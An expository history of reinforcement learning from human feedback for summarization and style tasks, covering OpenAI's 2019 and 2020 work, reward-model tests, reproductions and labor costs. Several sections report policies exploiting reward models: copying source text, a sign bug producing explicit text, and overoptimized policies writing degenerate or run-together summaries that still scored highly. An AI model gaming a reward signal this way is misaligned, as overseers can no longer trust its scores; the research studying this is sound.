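The policy beat people's own summaries by a wide margin but lost to a program that copied the first three sentences of the text. The policy had also learned to copy, taking 71 per cent of its sentences directly from the text for Reddit posts and 98 per cent for news articles, although nothing in the network's design favoured copying. In human-written summaries, 97 to 99 per cent of the sentences were new, according to OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019).

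The policy varied where it copied from. Its summaries of Reddit posts began with the post's first three words 28 per cent of the time, but only 0.2 per cent of the time when the post opened with a word such as "hi" or "okay". Ziegler and colleagues therefore called their policies "smart copiers". But they acknowledged that the untuned GPT-2 also skipped such openings, so the policy may have learned nothing from the labels except to copy.

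ROUGE, a standard measure that counts the word sequences a summary shares with a human-written one, gave a different ranking. By ROUGE, supervised fine-tuning did better than training on 60,000 labels alone on both kinds of text, and combining the two did best of all the trained models. The labelers preferred the copying policy, which was trained on the labels alone, to both of the others.

Copying did make the summaries accurate. The researchers checked 30 summaries from each model for each dataset. With the copying policy, 26 summaries of Reddit posts and 29 of news articles contained only supported statements. The numbers were 8 and 19 after supervised fine-tuning alone, and 6 and 6 for the untuned model. The models that paraphrased often swapped names or combined sentences that did not belong together.

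The paper treats online collection as important for summarization, but the evidence is weak. In the introduction, labelers are reported to have preferred the online policy on Reddit posts 71 per cent of the time, but the figure in the results table is 64 per cent. The 71 may be a slip, as it is also the rate of copying on those posts. If 64 per cent is correct, the advantage of online collection is only slightly larger than the apparent advantage of 30,000 labels over 60,000, which is almost certainly due to chance. The researchers could not afford to repeat runs with human labels, and they conceded that the online policy's lead in ROUGE on news articles might be largely noise. In favour of online collection, the online policy won by a similar margin on both kinds of text, and the researchers found that the offline summaries of Reddit posts were often inaccurate.

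### Why the labelers preferred copies

The instructions were part of the cause. They told labelers to reject summaries containing information that wasn't in the text, and they did not mention copying. The untuned GPT-2 sometimes copied sentences, and those summaries were accurate, so the labelers chose them and training made them more common.

That doesn't explain why the labelers preferred copies to human-written summaries. In a direct comparison, the first three sentences of the text beat the human-written summary 97 per cent of the time on Reddit posts and 89 per cent on news articles. Some of the Reddit summaries were poor. One person had summarized several paragraphs about a favourite musician as "Emma music gud yes very love magic", which is less informative than almost any copied sentence. Poor summaries can't explain the result for news articles, where the researchers found the human-written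 summaries accurate and better at conveying the overall message.

OpenAI attributed this to labelers taking a shortcut, which it described as "if the summary copies, then select it". A copied sentence is easy to recognize and almost always true, while checking a paraphrase means reading the article closely. OpenAI added that labelers want to work as quickly as possible.

The figures on agreement give this explanation some support. They show how often two people picked the same text out of four, where random answers would agree 25 per cent of the time:

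| Who agreed | Cheerful text | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Two researchers | 62% | 61% |
| Two labelers | 38% | 46% |
| A researcher and a labeler | 44% | 38% |

The paper's main text gives 38 and 46 per cent as the agreement between researchers and labelers, but its appendix, which has the full breakdown and the margins of error, gives them as the agreement between pairs of labelers. If the appendix is right, labelers agreed with one another more than with the researchers on summaries, but less on cheerful text. A shortcut that labelers share and researchers don't would produce the pattern seen for summaries, whereas careless mistakes would lower both kinds of agreement. But the difference on summaries, 8 percentage points, is not much larger than the margin of error, and the two researchers compared only 100 sets of texts per task, all from the untuned model.

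Even the researchers disagreed with one another about 40 per cent of the time. There is no agreed way to weigh a summary that is accurate but misses the main point against one that covers everything but gets a name wrong, so it is hard to tell a careless labeler from one with different priorities. Ziegler and colleagues suggested asking labelers to describe or correct a problem in a summary, since people who disagree about which fault is worst may still agree that both exist.

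Collecting labels online made it harder to check their quality. Scale AI tested its labelers by mixing in questions to which several trusted labelers had given the same answer. These questions used texts from the untuned model, so they looked less like the real questions as the policy changed. Labels also had to come back within about 30 minutes, and by the time the company identified a poor labeler, some of their answers might already have been used to train the reward model. For later work the team planned to alternate between collecting a large batch of labels and training on it, which they did in 2020.

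The final tests could not reveal the problem, because labelers from the same company judged the results by the same instructions. They preferred the policy's summaries to human-written ones 96 per cent of the time, which shows that the policy had learned what these labelers would choose. Ibarz's team had seen something similar in Pong, where the labelers rewarded hitting the ball more than scoring, but the game's score showed that something was wrong. Summaries had no such score, so the researchers had to read them and judge for themselves.

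### A reversed sign

Ziegler and colleagues also describe a bug they introduced while training a policy to write cheerful text. It reversed the sign of the reward, so the policy learned to write whatever the reward model scored lowest. This would normally produce incoherent text, presumably because it also turns the KL penalty into a bonus for moving away from GPT-2. But the bug reversed the sign of the penalty as well, which turned the bonus back into a penalty and kept the policy writing fluent English.

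Labelers had instructions to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, even if it was cheerful. Because a bug had flipped the sign of the reward, the policy soon wrote only sexually explicit text, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished.

In the 2018 Atari experiments, new labels could stop an agent from exploiting the reward model's mistakes. New labels would not have helped here, because the reward model was working properly, and a more accurate one would have made the text worse. A labeler who can only pick the best of four texts also has no way to report that all four are unacceptable. Ziegler and colleagues suggested giving labelers something like the Andon cord in Toyota's factories, which any worker can pull to stop the assembly line.

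### A reward model from 2,500 rated summaries

Böhm, Gao and colleagues, in Darmstadt and at Bar-Ilan University, worked on the same problem at the same time with far less data. Their paper, *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (2019), used existing ratings of 2,500 summaries of 500 news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. Each article had one human-written summary and four by different programs, and five crowd workers had rated each summary on a three-point scale.

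The team first found that ROUGE agreed poorly with these ratings. Among summaries of the same article, the correlation was below 0.3, and more than half of the summaries with good ROUGE scores did not get good ratings. Training a system to increase ROUGE therefore optimizes a poor substitute for what readers want.

The new reward model used BERT, an existing language model, to turn the article and the summary into numbers, and the team trained only a small network on top. The model could score a summary without a human-written one to compare it with. Five rated summaries of an article make ten pairs, so the team could also train the network on comparisons, with the same formula that Christiano and colleagues had used. This worked slightly better than predicting the ratings directly, raising the correlation with human ratings from 0.49 to 0.51.

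The researchers then used this reward to train two summarizers. The first selects sentences from the article. Five people rated its summaries of 30 articles at an average of 2.52 out of 3, compared with 2.27 and 1.66 for two earlier systems trained on ROUGE. For the second, they took an existing system that rephrases the sentences it selects and replaced ROUGE with the learned reward. Three people rated summaries of 20 articles, and the average rose from 1.75 to 2.20.

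These tests are small, but the second is a fairly direct comparison of the two rewards. The results also suggest why 2,500 rated summaries were enough. A system that can only choose sentences from an article has far fewer ways to exploit a reward model than one that can write anything. Copying also couldn't count as a failure in the first system, because the system could only copy, and the team had added a small bonus for choosing any of the first three sentences. The rephrased summaries got lower ratings than the copied ones, partly because they contained false statements. One said the boxer Mayweather had promised to be on time, when his opponent Pacquiao had made that promise.

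### Reusing the code

OpenAI released code for the offline version of the method, along with some of the labels and the smaller GPT-2. *GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation*, by the independent writer Gwern, describes an attempt to use it on folk tunes in text notation between November 2019 and January 2020. After about 7,400 ratings, collected over 23 rounds of training, the tuned model won only 93 of 210 blind comparisons with the untuned one.

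For a while the model could not learn, because every tune got the same reward. To make the texts easier to judge, Ziegler's team had written a rule that gave a fixed reward of −1 to any continuation without a full stop in the right place, and tunes in this notation rarely contain full stops. Even after Gwern removed the rule, the policy kept producing tunes that the reward model wrongly scored highly, many of which repeated the same few notes. Gwern suspected that there were too few ratings. The weaker KL penalty may also have contributed. Gwern had raised the KL target from 6 nats to 25 because the original setting seemed to prevent the model from exploring.

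Hugging Face had more success with the style tasks. Its version closely matched the learning curves of the original code, although part of OpenAI's data had been lost and the team had to substitute similar texts. One obstacle was a small difference in how two software libraries implement the Adam training algorithm. With the same settings, the newer library's first updates moved the policy about six times as far, measured by an approximate KL divergence.

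Summarization was much harder. A run took almost four days and cost nearly $3,000 on a machine rented for about $31 an hour. The reward rose during training, but the team had difficulty reproducing the copying and did not attempt a full reproduction. This is only weak evidence against the 2019 result, because the released code did not include online collection or the larger model. OpenAI's next project returned to the Reddit summaries in 2020. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) was the first open reproduction of how that project's results improved with model size.

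## 2020: summaries that people preferred to human-written ones

The 2019 summarization models copied text from their sources because labelers preferred copied summaries, so OpenAI focused first on the labelers in its next attempt. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) again trained language models to summarize Reddit posts, and this time people preferred the models' summaries to those the posters had written. The team also used larger models, built like GPT-3, with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters, up from 774 million in 2019, and collected labels in large batches between rounds of training.

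### Training the labelers

OpenAI hired about 80 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the labeling companies Scale and Lionbridge. It paid them by the hour, so they earned nothing extra by hurrying. The researchers compared many summaries themselves, discussed their disagreements with a few early labelers, and then wrote instructions. They defined a good summary as one that conveys the post to someone who can read only the summary.

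New contractors went through paid training, in which they sometimes saw immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept contractors who worked fast enough and agreed with them often enough. They answered the contractors' questions in a shared chat room and dismissed the weakest performers.

Before seeing a post, labelers read each summary and wrote down what it seemed to mean. This exposed ambiguities that a reader who already knew the story would overlook, and it made labelers think about a summary before they could recognise sentences copied from the post. They then marked on a nine-point scale which summary was better and how sure they were, although the reward model was trained only on which summary they preferred.

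On pairs of summaries from one model, labelers agreed with researchers 77 ± 2 per cent of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73 ± 4 per cent of the time, so the two rates are about equal. Both are much higher than the 2019 rates, partly because chance agreement is more likely with two texts than with the four used then. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect agreement, agreement between labelers and researchers on Reddit summaries rose from 17 in 2019 to 54 in 2020, while agreement among researchers barely changed, from 48 to 46. The rise was therefore probably due to labelers learning to judge summaries as the researchers did, rather than to the judgements becoming easier.

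For the training data as a whole, the team estimated agreement at 73 per cent, lower than the 77 per cent above, with a range from about 65 per cent for the least proficient labelers on the hardest pairs to 85 per cent for the best on the easiest. A majority vote of three labelers raised agreement with the researchers from 72 to 77 per cent, but the team usually collected only one label per pair so that it could cover more pairs. Discarding low-confidence labels made the reward model less accurate.

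Even careful labelers sometimes disagreed about which summary was better. In one post, a bride-to-be whose mother had left when she was a child was afraid she would cry while shopping for a dress, and was also having trouble with her bridal party. One summary covered both problems but included a false claim that she had doubts about trying on dresses. The other was accurate but left out most of the story. Four labelers chose the first and three chose the second.

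### Three steps, repeated in batches

The team began with supervised fine-tuning on human-written summaries, which the main policies of 2019 had never seen. From about 3 million Reddit posts it selected 123,169 whose summaries were 24 to 48 tokens long, so that differences in length would not decide too many comparisons. The resulting supervised model was the starting point for both the policy and the reward model. Three steps then followed:

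1. The program collects summaries of the same post from several sources, such as the current policy, the supervised model and the post's author. Labelers compare them in pairs.
2. The reward model trains on all the comparisons collected so far.
3. The policy writes a million summaries, one post at a time, and PPO adjusts it to increase the reward model's score.

The team trained the reward model with the same formula as in 2019, but with two summaries per comparison instead of four. They then shifted its scores so that the human-written summaries averaged 0. As in 2019, they subtracted a KL penalty from the reward. The penalty measured divergence from the supervised model and had a strength of 0.05.

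In practice the team followed these steps less neatly. According to the paper's breakdown, it trained successive reward models on about 10,800, 41,900, 47,100 and 64,700 labels, though the paper states the final total as 64,832. Only about 23 per cent of the final labels involved a summary from a policy trained by reinforcement learning. The rest mostly involved summaries written by supervised models or by the posts' authors. Stiennon and colleagues wrote that they had no systematic plan for choosing which summaries to send to labelers, and that a simpler scheme would probably have worked as well.

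Collecting labels in batches let the researchers check them before training, which had been difficult in 2019. In most batches they also repeated the comparison between the supervised model's summaries and the human-written ones to see whether the labelers' standards were drifting, and the result stayed roughly constant. They froze the final reward model while training the last policies, but it had learned from the output of earlier policies.

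The 2020 team also changed PPO's value function, which estimates the score that a summary will end up with. PPO needs this estimate to determine whether a word was a good choice. In 2019, a single network wrote the text and made the estimates. The estimates are poor early in training, and correcting them can damage the weights that the policy needs for writing. In 2020, the team used a separate value network that started as a copy of the reward model. In a direct test, this version reached a higher reward than the shared one but used more memory.

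### Results on Reddit posts

Labelers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter policy's summaries to the human-written ones 61 per cent of the time. They preferred the summaries from a supervised model ten times that size only 43 per cent of the time, and those from the 6.7-billion-parameter policy about 70 per cent of the time.

Part of this advantage came from length. The labelers tended to prefer longer summaries, and according to OpenAI's announcement, *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, the policies ended up at the longest length allowed. To correct for this, the team fitted a formula that predicted the labelers' choices from which models had written the summaries and the logarithm of the ratio of their lengths. With that logarithm set to zero, meaning summaries of equal length, the formula predicted that the larger policy would still win about 65 per cent of the time. Length explained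 about a third of its lead over the supervised model of the same size.

The labelers also rated summaries from 1 to 7 for accuracy, coherence, coverage of the important points, and overall quality. The policies scored higher than the supervised models on all four, with the largest gain in coverage. The labelers gave a perfect overall score to 45 per cent of the larger policy's summaries, 20 per cent of the supervised model's, and 23 per cent of the human-written ones.

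For example, one post was by a woman with two jobs who had forgotten to give one boss her schedule for the other job, so she had no shifts that week. The supervised model's summary incorrectly described her as scheduled for the wrong week, and it scored 3 overall. The policy's summary was accurate and included her question about how to redeem herself, and it scored 5. The woman's own summary scored 6 because it also mentioned that the boss was intimidating.

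The copying had largely gone. Stiennon and colleagues measured the share of a summary's word pairs that also appear in the same order in the post. It was 46 per cent for the larger policy, 49 per cent for the supervised model and 61 per cent for the model before any fine-tuning. The smaller policy copied slightly more than its supervised counterpart, 53 against 49 per cent. Labelers also gave low ratings to summaries made of a post's opening sentences, unlike the labelers of 2019.

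The labelers' training probably mattered a great deal to this result, but the policies also now started from a model that had learned to paraphrase, and the filter had removed many of the worst human-written summaries. The team never trained a policy on labels from the old, less closely supervised process, so its experiments can't show how much each of these changes contributed.

Beating the human-written summaries is also a modest achievement. Reddit users wrote them for their own purposes, often in a hurry. A NeurIPS reviewer of *Learning to summarize with human feedback* (2020), the version of the paper accepted by that conference, described such summaries as usually noisy. OpenAI wrote that its models had "likely not reached human-level performance", since a careful writer could do better than these references. The judges were OpenAI's own labelers, who had learned the same definition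 of quality as the people whose choices had trained the policy. That was also true in 2019, but this time the researchers checked a sample of the final judgements and agreed with 73 per cent of them, as often as the labelers agreed with each other.

### News articles without news training

The team then tested the policies on news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. The models' pretraining on web text had included news, but their fine-tuning had included no news summaries, and the reward model had been trained only on comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. The table shows the summaries' average overall rating, from 1 to 7, and their average length.

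| Source of the summary | Rating | Characters |
|---|---|---|
| 6.7-billion supervised model, trained on Reddit | 4.41 | 127 |
| 6.7-billion policy, trained on Reddit comparisons | 5.25 | 175 |
| 6.7-billion supervised model, trained on news | 5.40 | 300 |
| Human-written summary | 5.54 | 314 |
| T5, a Google model with 11 billion parameters, trained on news | 5.92 | 316 |
| First three sentences of the article | 6.23 | 475 |

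The policy nearly matched a model of the same size trained on news summaries, though its summaries were little more than half as long. OpenAI claimed that the policy would outrank the human-written summaries at equal length. This is a large extrapolation, because the policy's summaries rarely differed from their average length by more than 60 characters, and the human-written ones were about 140 characters longer. The paper notes that the lengths hardly overlap, which makes a direct comparison difficult.

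*Dataset Reset Policy Optimization for RLHF* (2024) later found the same ranking. GPT-4 judged summaries of news articles, and a policy trained with PPO on Reddit won 8.5 per cent of its comparisons, while a model fine-tuned on news won 10.5 per cent.

The last row of the table shows that better-trained labelers still preferred copied news sentences, a preference that OpenAI had blamed on a shortcut in 2019. The researchers examined 143 of their judgements and found 20 in which the copied sentences scored at least three points higher than the human-written summary. In 13 of these cases the human-written summary left out a key point, and in 10 it contained information that wasn't in the article. The likely reason is that the human-written summaries are highlights that the news site printed for readers who had already seen the headline. Labelers in 2019 may therefore sometimes have preferred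 copied sentences because the human-written summaries were poor, rather than out of laziness.

### What the reward model had learned

To measure how accuracy depends on scale, Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models of seven sizes, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy by about 1.1 per cent, and doubling the model size raised it by about 1.8 per cent. At these rates, doubling the model size improves accuracy about as much as tripling the number of comparisons.

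The next table shows how often various judges picked the same summary as a labeler. Both summaries in a pair came from the same model, so no judge could score well just by recognising the better model.

| Judge | Reddit, 6.7B supervised model | Reddit, 6.7B policy | News, 6.7B supervised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another labeler | 70.8% | 60.4% | 66.9% |
| 6.7B reward model | 69.7% | 62.3% | 66.5% |
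| 1.3B reward model | 67.5% | 57.4% | 64.8% |
| Rule: pick the longer summary | 56.9% | 55.8% | 62.4% |
| ROUGE | 56.9% | 49.9% | 55.2% |

The larger reward model predicted a labeler's choice about as well as another labeler did. Agreement was lower for both on the policy's own summaries, because good summaries of the same post are hard to tell apart, and ROUGE did no better than chance. On news, always picking the longer summary predicted labelers' choices almost as well as the smaller reward model did. (The paper's main text gives 62.4 per cent as that model's accuracy on news, but the figure seems to come from the wrong column of the appendix, the one for length.) The reward models' success on news is therefore weaker evidence that they can judge quality in general than the rates alone suggest.

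The team also built pairs of summaries in which one was known to be better. Labelers made small edits to improve existing summaries, and the larger reward model scored the edited version higher 82.8 per cent of the time, while a separate group of people preferred it 84.1 per cent of the time. When the researchers swapped the roles of people in a summary, for example by attributing the boyfriend's actions to the girlfriend, the model scored the original higher in 97.2 per cent of cases. Word-overlap measures mostly miss such swaps because nearly all the words stay the same.

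Other tests exposed weaknesses:

- When an edit made a summary both better and shorter, the larger reward model favoured it only 62.6 per cent of the time. People did so 76.4 per cent of the time.
- The model gave a post's title a higher score than the same title written twice in only 58.4 per cent of cases.
- The smaller model usually gave a higher score to a summary once the researchers had added "What should I do?" at the end, even for posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, whose authors aren't asking for advice. The larger model made this mistake about a quarter of the time.

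The mistake with the added question may have arisen because nearly two thirds of the posts were about relationships, where people usually want advice, so a good summary often included a closing question. The model's judgement could be uneven. In one published example, a friend had smashed the writer's phone, and when a labeler corrected "lost a good friend" to "lost a good phone", the score fell by 0.64.

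### When more reward meant worse summaries

A reward model with such tendencies can give poor summaries high scores. The team wanted to know how far it could optimize a policy before this happened, so it trained a series of policies against the third reward model, which had 1.3 billion parameters, using weaker and weaker KL penalties. Labelers then compared each policy's summaries with the human-written ones.

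With a strong penalty, the summaries improved as the reward model predicted. As the penalty weakened, predicted quality kept rising, but the labelers' preference for the summaries levelled off and then fell. Researchers now call this overoptimization and have since measured it in more detail.

The most extreme policy ended 250 nats away from the supervised model, compared with 14 and 18 for the two policies in the main results. Its summary of a post about a 28-year-old man who wanted to take up gymnastics began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby". In nearly all its published summaries, somebody "stubbornly" does something, the writer lists the damage, and the text ends with a misspelt plea for help. The summaries still convey roughly what the post was about. They are also long and end with a request for help, matching two of the biases the team had found in its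 reward models.

The team could not tell from the predicted reward where the decline began, so they had to ask people. OpenAI reported that the best summaries scored about as high as the top 1 per cent of the human-written ones.

ROUGE did worse under the same kind of pressure. For this comparison the team used best-of-N, a method without any further training. The supervised model writes $N$ summaries of a post, and the program keeps the one with the highest score. The distance from the supervised model is then

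$$\text{KL} = \ln N - \frac{N-1}{N},$$

or 3.2 nats for $N = 64$ and 6.6 nats for $N = 2{,}048$, the largest number in the experiment. Selection by ROUGE stopped improving the summaries sooner than selection by any of three reward models, and at a much lower level of quality. This happened even though ROUGE had an unfair advantage, because it scores each candidate against the human-written summary, and the reward model doesn't see that summary. At the same average reward, best-of-N and PPO produced summaries of similar quality, but PPO moved further from the supervised model to get there.

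### The cost, and a missing comparison

Collecting the 64,832 comparisons took thousands of hours of labelers' time and much of the researchers' time. Training the larger policy with PPO took about 320 GPU-days. OpenAI argued that this was still cheaper than scaling up, because a small policy trained on comparisons had beaten a supervised model ten times larger.

That argument leaves out the option of paying labelers to write summaries. The supervised models learned from summaries by Reddit users, while the policies benefited from thousands of hours of work by trained labelers. In a fair comparison, the same labelers would spend the same number of hours writing good summaries, and a model would be fine-tuned on those. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledged this and called such a baseline prohibitively expensive. Without that baseline, the results show that the labelers' work improved the summaries,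 but not that comparing summaries was a better use of their time than writing them.

Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*, came closest to the missing experiment. They took a fixed number of examples, up to 20,000, and varied the split between written summaries and comparisons from the 2020 data. They trained two newer models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, with DPO (direct preference optimization), which trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Below 1,000 examples, written summaries alone worked best. With more examples, it was better for most of them to be comparisons. A set of 5,000 examples, a quarter of them written summaries, did as well as a set of 20,000 in which three quarters were written summaries.

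This result favours comparisons, but the written summaries again came from Reddit. The study also treated writing a summary and making a comparison as equal effort, although writing usually takes longer. The test therefore shows that comparisons add something that more Reddit summaries don't, but leaves open whether summaries by trained labelers would have added as much.

### Reproductions

Huang and colleagues rebuilt the procedure in 2024 with Pythia, a family of open language models, using versions with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They trained each model four times from different random starting points. The language model GPT-3.5 replaced the human judges and chose the best 6.9-billion-parameter policy's summary over the human-written one nearly 80 per cent of the time. The policies beat their supervised counterparts at every summary length, but their lead over the human-written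 summaries grew with length, either because longer summaries were better or because GPT-3.5 was biased towards them.

As the reward models grew, their accuracy rose from 62.8 to 66.9 to 68.9 per cent, or about 2.2 points per doubling in size, close to the 1.8 points reported in 2020. The results match well considering that the data were not identical. OpenAI's released training set contains 92,858 comparisons, more than the 2020 paper reports. For PPO, Huang's team reused the 116,722 posts from supervised fine-tuning, guessing that OpenAI had done the same, but the 2020 paper's appendix mentions a pool of 287,790 posts.

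Unintended overoptimization also occurred in the reproduction. Two of the four smallest policies drifted about 50 and 85 nats from the supervised model, with the same penalty strength that OpenAI had used. At 85 nats the penalty subtracts 4.25 points from the reward, but these two runs still ended with higher rewards than the others. GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries less than 20 per cent of the time. The two policies had learned to run whole sentences together without spaces.

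Newer studies use the same data as a standard test, and they also find that PPO improves on supervised training, though by different margins. In *Explainable reinforcement learning from human feedback to improve alignment* (2025), GPT-4 preferred PPO policies to supervised models 70.4 per cent of the time with Pythia and 68.4 per cent with Llama 2. *Reinforcement Learning via Value Gradient Flow* (2026) reports a smaller gain. Against the human-written summaries, a supervised Pythia model won 48.5 per cent of the time, PPO 57.3, best-of-N 58.3 and DPO 61.2. On these figures, training on comparisons helped, but PPO was not the best way to use them. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) kept PPO and improved its results by correcting the reward model during training.

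These studies could all use OpenAI's labels. *Aligning Language Models for Icelandic Legal Text Summarization* (2025) describes an attempt to apply the procedure to Icelandic court rulings with a 1.3-billion-parameter model. At first the policy received high rewards for blank lines, random characters and unfinished words. Rescaling the rewards made training more stable, but the final model's summaries scored no higher than before on ROUGE, the measure that had failed to track quality in 2020.

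## How much human labour the reward models saved

A reward model saves labour by scoring behaviour that no human reviews. In the 2017 Atari experiments, labelers compared clips amounting to about 0.5 per cent of the agent's play. For summaries in 2019 and 2020, labelers compared about an eighth as much text as the policy wrote during training. The table shows how these shares are calculated from the figures reported by Christiano et al., Ibarz et al., Ziegler et al. and Stiennon et al.

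| Experiment | Labels | Output in those labels | Output during training | Share | Actions per label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari, 2017 | 5,500 | 275,000 steps | 50 million steps | 0.55% | 9,100 |
| Atari, 2018 | 6,800 | 340,000 steps | 50 million steps | 0.68% | 7,400 |
| Writing style, 2019 | 5,000 | 20,000 texts | 2 million texts | 1% | 9,600 |
| Summaries, 2019 | 60,000 | 240,000 texts | 2 million texts | 12% | 2,500 |
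| Summaries, 2020 | 64,832 | 129,664 texts | 1 million texts | 13% | 740 |

Each Atari comparison covers two 25-step clips, each 2019 comparison covers four texts, and each 2020 comparison covers two texts. In the last column, each joystick move or token counts as one action, and every text is counted as if it reached its maximum length.

The Atari labels of 2017 look more than 20 times as efficient as the summary labels of 2020 when measured by share, but about 12 times as efficient when measured by actions per label. The style task does slightly better than Atari on the second measure.

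The shares for text are also upper estimates. In 2019, 5 per cent of the questions went to five labelers each, and the label counts include all five answers. The 60,000 labels for summaries cover about 50,000 different questions, which lowers the share to 10 per cent. In 2020, a human had written one of the two summaries in 44 per cent of comparisons. That leaves about 101,000 summaries written by models, or 10 per cent of what the policy wrote.

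Only about 23,000 of those 101,000 summaries came from policies trained by reinforcement learning, and none came from the two final policies. In the style tasks, the policies trained on offline labels learned only from judgements of texts written by the model they had started from. For these experiments, the share is a ratio of two quantities of text, not the fraction of the final policy's writing that labelers saw while it trained.

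### Shares and hours

A low share can also result from an inefficient learning algorithm. If another algorithm had learned an Atari game equally well in 5 million steps from the same 5,500 labels, the share would have risen to 5.5 per cent, although the labelers had done the same work. Language models can already write when they start, so they need less reinforcement learning than an Atari agent that starts with random weights, and this alone raises their share.

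Hours of work are a better measure of labour. In 2017, contractors took an average of 3 to 5 seconds per comparison. At that speed, the 700 comparisons for a robot task take 35 to 58 minutes, and the 5,500 for an Atari game take 4.6 to 7.6 hours. Christiano and colleagues report that none of their experiments needed more than 5 hours. The full 2018 schedule takes about 9 hours per game.

The 2020 summarization project took thousands of hours of human labour. If that means at least 2,000 hours, each comparison took nearly two minutes on average. Labelers had to write down what each summary seemed to mean, read a Reddit post, and then compare the two summaries. The 2017 labelers watched two clips, each less than two seconds long.

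The number of comparisons can be a misleading measure of human labour when some comparisons take longer than others. Christiano and colleagues collected about 100 times as many comparisons as Akrour's team had in its 2012 and 2014 experiments, but estimated that they needed less than ten times as much human time. Akrour's team had asked people to compare whole attempts at a task, which take much longer to judge than the short clips Christiano's team used.

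### The claims of 2017

According to the preprint abstract of the 2017 paper, people gave feedback on "less than 1%" of the agent's interactions with its environment. The conference abstract gives the figure as "about 0.1%".

The first figure fits the Atari experiments, but the second, 0.1 per cent, doesn't. That share of 50 million steps would be 50,000 steps, or 1,000 comparisons, and the team collected 5,500. The paper's conclusion also gives a reduction of "roughly 3 orders of magnitude", which agrees with 0.1 per cent, but the reduction in steps was a factor of about 180, or a little over two orders of magnitude. Dividing steps by labels gives about 9,100, nearly four orders of magnitude, but that counts each 50-step comparison as a single step.

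The paper's "less than 1%" figure does not hold for all its experiments. The Enduro agent that learned to keep level with other cars was trained on about 1,300 comparisons and 4 million frames of play. The compared clips total about 65,000 steps, which is 1.6 per cent of the play if each frame is one step, or 6.5 per cent if the 4 million are raw game frames, of which the agent saw one in four.

Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels took about 5 hours and cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for a day of computing. Paying someone to watch all of the play would have cost thousands of dollars. The team argued that there was already little to gain from using even fewer labels. On their figures, halving the number of labels would have cut the cost of a run by less than a third.

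This estimate covers one successful run with labelers paid the minimum wage. It leaves out the time spent writing the instructions and the cost of failed runs. It also applies only to tasks that a person can judge in a few seconds.

By 2020, needing fewer labels would have saved a lot of money. Training the larger summarization policy by reinforcement learning took about 320 GPU-days, but collecting the comparisons took at least 400 times as long as labeling one Atari game. The summarization labels were also reused more than the Atari labels from 2017, which were mostly useful for one run of one agent. The same set was used for the two final policies and reward models of seven sizes. OpenAI then released the labels, and later researchers trained on them without paying for new ones.

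### Work that the label counts leave out

The counts of training labels leave out some of the human effort behind these results. In 2019, Scale AI tested its labelers with extra questions and threw away the answers of those who did badly, and the counts include neither the test questions nor the discarded answers. Ziegler and colleagues wrote that for a short training run this overhead "can easily dominate the actual label requirements", so a policy trained on 5,000 labels may have required more than 10,000 judgements. The overhead was modest for longer runs, and a company that already knows which of its workers are good can spread it over several tasks.

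Testing the policies took as much human labour as training one of them, because there was no true reward to score them automatically. The 2019 paper reports 11 match-ups between summarizers on each of two sets of texts. In each match-up, three labelers judged each of 1,024 texts. That makes 67,584 judgements, more than the 60,000 labels used to train any single policy.

The Atari studies also saved labour during development by generating synthetic labels from the true reward, which let Ibarz's team try many variations without extra human work. For a task without a built-in score, people would have to supply the labels for every variation, including those that failed.

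Stiennon and colleagues spent a lot of time supervising labelers in 2020. About 10 to 20 per cent of each labeler's questions came from a shared pool, which the researchers used to measure agreement. They also held office hours, discussed disagreements in video calls and made comparisons themselves. They list their time as one of the main resources the project required but do not say how much they spent. In 2017, written instructions provided some of the same guidance with less effort, since for most of the robot tasks they came close to defining the reward.

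The language models had also learned a great deal before anyone compared their outputs. The 2020 models had trained on 200 to 300 billion tokens from web pages, books and Wikipedia. For the style tasks, Ziegler's team first fine-tuned GPT-2 on a collection of novels, so the policy had already learned the style of fiction before it was trained on the labelers' comparisons. The 2020 summarizers had learned from about 117,000 summaries by Reddit users, nearly two for every comparison. OpenAI got these summaries for free, but a team working on a task that people don't already do in public would have to pay for examples.

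Demonstrations are easier to compare with labels in hours of human time, because a recording takes as long to make as it does to play back. The recordings that Ibarz and colleagues used for all nine games total 5.6 hours, less than the labelling time for one full run. In Qbert, an agent trained on 1.4 hours of demonstrations and the smallest schedule of labels, about 1.5 hours, played better than one trained on 9 hours of labels and no demonstrations. It used about a third of the human time, not counting the years the game tester had spent becoming good at games.

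The team scaled each game's scores so that 0 was random play and 1 was the best result in any condition. With demonstrations and automatic labels added to 3,400 labels, the worst game still scored higher than the median game did with 6,800 labels and no demonstrations. The few hours of demonstrations were the most productive human time in either Atari study, at least in games where random play rarely makes progress.

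### Choosing which questions to ask

The results up to 2020 give little support to the idea that a program could save labour, without any loss, by picking out the comparisons that teach the reward model the most. Choosing pairs on which the three reward models disagreed sometimes worked worse than choosing random pairs in 2017, and worked no better than choosing random clips in 2018.

The language-model teams did not test techniques for selecting which examples people should label. Ziegler and colleagues pointed out that people's answers are used only to train the reward model, which is ordinary supervised learning, so any existing technique for choosing batches of examples to label could be applied to the policy's outputs. They suggested choosing the batch expected to reduce uncertainty most, examples that would change the network's weights a lot, or examples unlike those already labeled.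 The 2020 summarization team collected labels in batches, which suits such techniques, but picked the sources of the summaries by what seemed best at the time.

Text is a harder case because much of the training compares outputs from the same policy, which are often so similar that careful people disagree about which is better. A reward model may be uncertain about such a pair because it has not learned enough or because the two texts are about equally good. A label helps in the first case but is close to random in the second. A program that selects pairs only for predictions near 50 per cent can't distinguish the two cases, and may use much of the labelers' time on ties.

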